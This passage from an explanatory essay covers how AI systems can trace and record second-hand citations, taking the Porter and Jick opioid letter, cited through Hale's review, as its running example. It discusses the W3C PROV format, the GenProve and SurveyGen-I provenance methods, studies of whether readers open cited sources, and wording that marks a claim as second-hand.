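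In those cases APA style uses the words "as cited in". The library page *Citing a secondary source using "as cited in" in APA style?* describes a student who finds a 1982 work by Rabbitt cited in a 2014 work by Lyon and colleagues. The student names both in the text but puts only the 2014 work in the reference list. The University of Bristol has a similar rule and includes the page where the student found the claim, as in "Neville (1990 cited Wilson 1998, p.89)", so that a reader doesn't have to search all of Wilson's book.

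An AI system could follow the reference-list rule by linking only to documents it has retrieved. It could still name an original source it has not opened in the text, or link to that source with a label such as "not opened".

Under Wikipedia's "say where you read it" rule, an editor who finds Smith's claim in Jones's book should cite Jones, and can add that Jones was citing Smith. Wikipedia's page on citing sources lists verification by readers as a main reason for citing. Editors don't have to credit the search engine or library catalog that led them to a book. The same exception makes sense for AI systems. An index that only locates Hale's review doesn't need a mention, but the record should include a model that summarizes the review for another model, because its summary can change the claim.

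Many newsrooms credit the outlet that first reported a story, even after their own reporters have confirmed it. This credit rewards the outlet's work but doesn't necessarily identify who supplied the facts in the later article. An AI system that follows this custom should therefore distinguish "first reported by" from "taken from".

### A record for each claim

A citation in a sentence has room for two names at most, so the rest of the chain needs a separate record. Ouilhet Olmos proposes one, which he calls an *evidence contract*, and fills it in for the Damasio claim. Here are the same fields for the claim about addiction:

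| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Generated claim | Addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids |
| Claim supplier | Hale's 2001 review |
| Intermediary's author | Hale, a person |
| Credited source | Porter and Jick's 1980 letter |
| Retrieved directly | No |
| Hop count | Two (letter to review, review to answer) |
| Support in the credited source | Not checked |
| Means of correction | Open the letter; report the error to the system's operator |

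Recording who wrote the intermediary matters because in the Damasio case the system had written it itself. "Not checked" is also a useful entry, since a reader could take a blank to mean the claim had passed the check. If the system later opens the letter, it can change that entry to "partial: hospital patients with no history of addiction only".

As in the Damasio trace, the record would also include the wording at each stage: the answer's sentence, Hale's sentence and the text of the letter, once the system has opened it.

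Correction is the least developed part of the proposal. Ouilhet Olmos can edit Alicia's synthesis by hand, but he has not built a control that marks a claim as invalid. A user of a public system can't edit Hale's review, but the system's operator could use the records to find every answer that drew on it and correct or withdraw the ones that repeat the error.

### Recording the chain in a standard format

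A record is more useful if other programs can read it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general format called PROV in 2013. PROV describes *entities*, such as documents or sentences, the *activities* that produced them, and the *agents* responsible, who can be people, organizations or programs. Three of its relations between entities are especially useful here:

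- *Derivation* means that someone made one entity by changing or building on another. PROV writes this as `wasDerivedFrom`.
- *Quotation* is a derivation that repeats all or part of an entity, whether or not the person repeating it is the original author (`wasQuotedFrom`).
- *Primary source* links an entity to something produced by an agent with direct experience of the topic, at the time and without hindsight (`hadPrimarySource`).

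The addiction claim would need at least these statements:

```
answer sentence    wasQuotedFrom      Hale's sentence
Hale's sentence    hadPrimarySource   the 1980 letter
Hale's sentence    wasAttributedTo    Hale
answer sentence    wasAttributedTo    the AI system
```

The answer repeats Hale's words exactly, so `wasQuotedFrom` is the right relation even though the answer has no quotation marks. The link from Hale's sentence to the letter is less certain. The program's only evidence for it is Hale's citation of the letter, which Hale may have copied from another source. The W3C lets each field decide what counts as a primary source, so a valid PROV record can still list the wrong one.

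PROV also has no built-in scale of reliability, so a system that grades its sources, as hadith critics graded transmitters, would have to add the grades itself. Silvello notes that some fact databases already carry PROV labels, but that developers have not connected them to language models.

### Labeling how a sentence uses its source

A record can also show what the model did with the source. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to label every sentence it writes. Each label gives the source document, the sentence within that document and one of three relations: *quotation* (direct reuse), *compression* (a summary) or *inference* (a conclusion the model drew from the source).

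The training data consisted of questions with source documents and labeled answers. GPT-4o proposed the labels, and human reviewers checked them. The model learned from 12,540 of these examples. Further training on 5,256 examples rewarded it for correct labels and for answers that resembled the reference answers.

Wei and colleagues then scored the labels by F1, which combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of expected labels that are present. A label counts as correct only if the document, sentence and relation all match. GenProve scored 51.2 out of 100, GLM-4.5, the best of the 14 other models, scored 44.6, and GPT-5 scored 17.9. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only GenProve was trained on this dataset.

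| What GenProve had to get right | F1 |
|---|---|
| The document only | 92.4 |
| Document, sentence and relation, for quotations | 65.3 |
| The same, for inferences | 29.4 |
| The same, for compressions | 25.8 |

GenProve nearly always identified the right document, but it was much worse at identifying which sentence it had used and how. It did worst on summaries and inferences, where readers most need help because the answer's wording no longer matches the source.

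Improving the labels can also make the answer worse. When Wei and colleagues removed the reward for resembling the reference answer, the label score rose to 60.3, but the answers became much less like the references.

A reader who sees the label "quotation" would expect the source's exact words, but the label can also cover a paraphrase. In the paper's main example, the source states that Henry VIII sought to annul his marriage because his wife had not produced a male heir. The model's sentence, which is labeled "quotation", describes him as trying to end the marriage "due to the absence of a male heir".

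These labels also cover only the last hop. If a system copied Hale's sentence, the correct label would be "quotation", which looks like the safest of the three. That label would be accurate about Hale's review but would not show that the hospital condition was missing.

### Following a citation back to the origin

A system can look for that kind of error by following the reference in the passage it has read. *SurveyGen-I* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that follows such references while it writes surveys of scientific research. It searches each retrieved passage for citation markers, such as "[17]" or "(Ge et al., 2023)". A language model then selects the markers that point to the original source of an important idea or result. The program looks up those papers in Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and adds their abstracts to the text the model writes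 from. Each abstract stays linked to the passage that cited it, so the program keeps a record of the intermediary source.

For the addiction claim, the program would find "(Porter and Jick, 1980)" in Hale's sentence, and the model would probably decide to follow it. The method might then fail because the cited source is a letter to the editor, and such letters usually have no abstract.

An abstract may leave out a subgroup or a side effect that the full text reports, so a system that has read only the abstract should say so in its record. "Porter and Jick, abstract only" would be a more accurate entry than "retrieved".

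The lookup can also go wrong. In the example from Chen and colleagues, "(Ge et al., 2023)" leads to *Preserve Your Own Correlation: A New Reward-Balanced Fine-Tuning Method*, with an abstract about aligning language models. The real *Preserve Your Own Correlation* (2023) is about generating video. Chen and colleagues may have made up the details as an illustration, or a model may have invented them. In either case, a tracing program should compare the title and abstract it finds with the database entry and with the claim being traced.

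Turning off tracing reduced the average number of references per survey from 286 to 225 and the overall quality score from 4.77 to 4.60 out of 5. The count doesn't show whether the extra references were the right ones. The quality scores are weak evidence because they came from GPT-4o-mini, the same model that wrote the surveys. The component scores are also all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that each average covers only seven surveys. A better test would use claims with known origins and measure how often the program found the right paper and corrected the claim.

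### When to stop

The natural place to stop tracing a claim is its origin, which here is Porter and Jick's letter. A web search can't retrieve the hospital records behind the letter.

Often it makes sense to stop earlier. Opening the next source is worthwhile if:

chance that it changes the answer × harm from leaving the error > cost of opening it

If the chance that a citation is wrong is 20%, roughly the rate of citation errors in scholarly papers, the system should open the source whenever the harm from an error would be more than five times the effort of checking. Nobody can measure either amount exactly, but many cases are clear anyway. The system should read a five-sentence letter if someone may decide whether to take opioids based on the answer, but it doesn't need to order a rare book to answer a quiz question about a minor battle.

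The passage itself can suggest that the chance is higher than usual. In *When do we need to cite the original source?*, Northeastern University's library advises finding the original when the information first appeared there, when the other source's credibility is in doubt, or when context is missing. Hale's sentence lacks context because a reader can't tell which patients took the drugs or for how long.

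If the original is behind a paywall, the system can look for a free version, such as the author's manuscript, and record which version it read. If it can't find one, or if the original is lost, it should cite both the original and the source that describes it, and make clear that it hasn't read the original.

The original source can also be harder to interpret than a good review. One small trial may show a large benefit by chance, and a model that reads only that trial may take the result at face value. A review that combines ten trials shows how that result compares with the others. The review is also the original source of its combined estimate, so citing it for that estimate isn't second-hand citation.

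Sometimes a claim's original source is the wrong evidence for the question. A system can quote Porter and Jick's letter accurately and still leave the user badly informed, because the letter has no data on people who take opioids at home for chronic pain. A careful recent review of those patients would be more useful than either Hale or the letter, so tracing a claim can show that the system needs to search again.

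### Do readers open the sources?

Most readers don't open the sources an answer cites. Pew Research Center (2025) analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports Pew's finding that users clicked on a source inside Google's AI summaries in 1% of visits.

People check more often in experiments, probably because someone has asked them to judge the answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system. They clicked on a source for 26% of the answers that had sources, but 189 participants never clicked on one. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students judge answers from nine real systems. ChatGPT had the highest click rate, at about 12%, and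 satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5 across the systems.

Citations increase trust even when readers don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants got random links taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though less than when the links were relevant. Five citations increased trust no more than one did. They hovered over a citation, which revealed its address, for only 9.8% of the answers that had any. They tended to trust an answer less when they had checked, but they may have checked because they already doubted it.

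*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found much the same with 4,927 Americans. Reference links made people trust AI search results more and feel more willing to share them, and the increase was no smaller when the links were broken or invented.

Sources can still make people more careful. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 78% of participants accepted wrong answers that had neither an explanation nor sources. Adding sources lowered this to 68% and raised acceptance of correct answers from 67% to 73%. The sources were real and mostly accurate, even when the answer was wrong, so a reader who clicked could often find the mistake. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% of the time for those who had sources but didn't click.

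A second-hand citation may not give readers this protection. Someone who clicks on Hale's review will find the same sentence that appears in the answer and may become more confident in a claim that the letter doesn't support.

### How to show a chain

None of these experiments showed readers a whole provenance chain, but other studies of how to present sources offer some guidance. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people to research a controversial topic with a chatbot and write a short essay. Some participants saw no sources, and the others saw them in one of four layouts:

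| Layout | Times the mouse moved over a source, per person |
|---|---|
| List below the answer | 26.7 |
| Sidebar beside the answer | 24.0 |
| Card that appears over a citation | 5.2 |
| List that opens on request | 3.8 |

In every layout, people clicked through to a source less than once on average. Some of the cursor movement over visible sources may have been accidental, since a cursor can easily cross a large card on its way to something else. Even so, people had a better chance of noticing a source when it was already on the screen.

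When there were only a few citations, people who saw the list or the sidebar reported learning less than those who saw no sources. The coefficients He and Liu report suggest that this disadvantage disappeared at about 25 citations. The sidebar layout also made people agree more with the position they were researching.

Short excerpts may work better than links. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people said they wanted sources but sometimes found it too much effort to click through them, and interviewees suggested showing the relevant passage beside the answer. *Learning from AVA* (2026) tested a research assistant whose citations lead to a specific page, and 17 of 20 participants gave this feature the top rating for usefulness. They mostly checked surprising or numerical claims. For the addiction claim, a system could show Hale's sentence next to the matching sentence from the letter,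 so a reader could spot the missing condition without opening either document.

A single score for the whole chain is riskier. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a display of how much evidence supports a text, which they set by hand so that it was always right. With the display, 81 readers rated true summaries 4.15 points higher than false ones. Without it, readers couldn't tell the two apart.

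The automatic version was much less accurate. On 200 answers from a language model, the amount of evidence a search found was no better than chance at separating true answers from false ones. The method also counts different web domains as separate sources, so Porter and Jick's claim would look well supported if three sites repeated it. Readers who relied on the correct display would probably have relied on a wrong one too.

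### Wording the sentence

Since so few people open the sources, the sentence itself has to show that a claim is second-hand. Some languages do this in their grammar. In Cuzco Quechua, spoken in Peru, *parashanmi* means that it is raining and that the speaker has direct evidence, such as seeing the rain. *Parashansi* means that the speaker was told it is raining. The ending *-si* lets speakers pass on a claim without vouching for it. Unlike the Turkish ending *-mIş*, it doesn't also cover inference.

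English has no equivalent of the Quechua ending that marks a claim as second-hand, but a writer can mark each such claim with "according to". Unlike the Quechua ending, this phrase also names the source. A general note at the end of an answer that "some information comes from secondary sources" wouldn't show which claims it covers.

An answer that has read only Hale could put it this way:

> According to a 2001 review by Hale, a 1980 letter by Porter and Jick found that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids. This answer relies on Hale's account of the letter.

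The second sentence is there because a citation can raise trust even when nobody checks it. Without it, a reader may assume that the system has read a letter in a famous medical journal. If the system does open the letter, it can write a better answer:

> In 1980, Porter and Jick reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Their letter has no evidence about people who take opioids at home.

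This version no longer needs to cite Hale, because the system took the claim from the letter itself. The record should still show that the system found the letter through Hale's review and that the review left out the hospital condition, so that the system can correct earlier answers that relied on the review.
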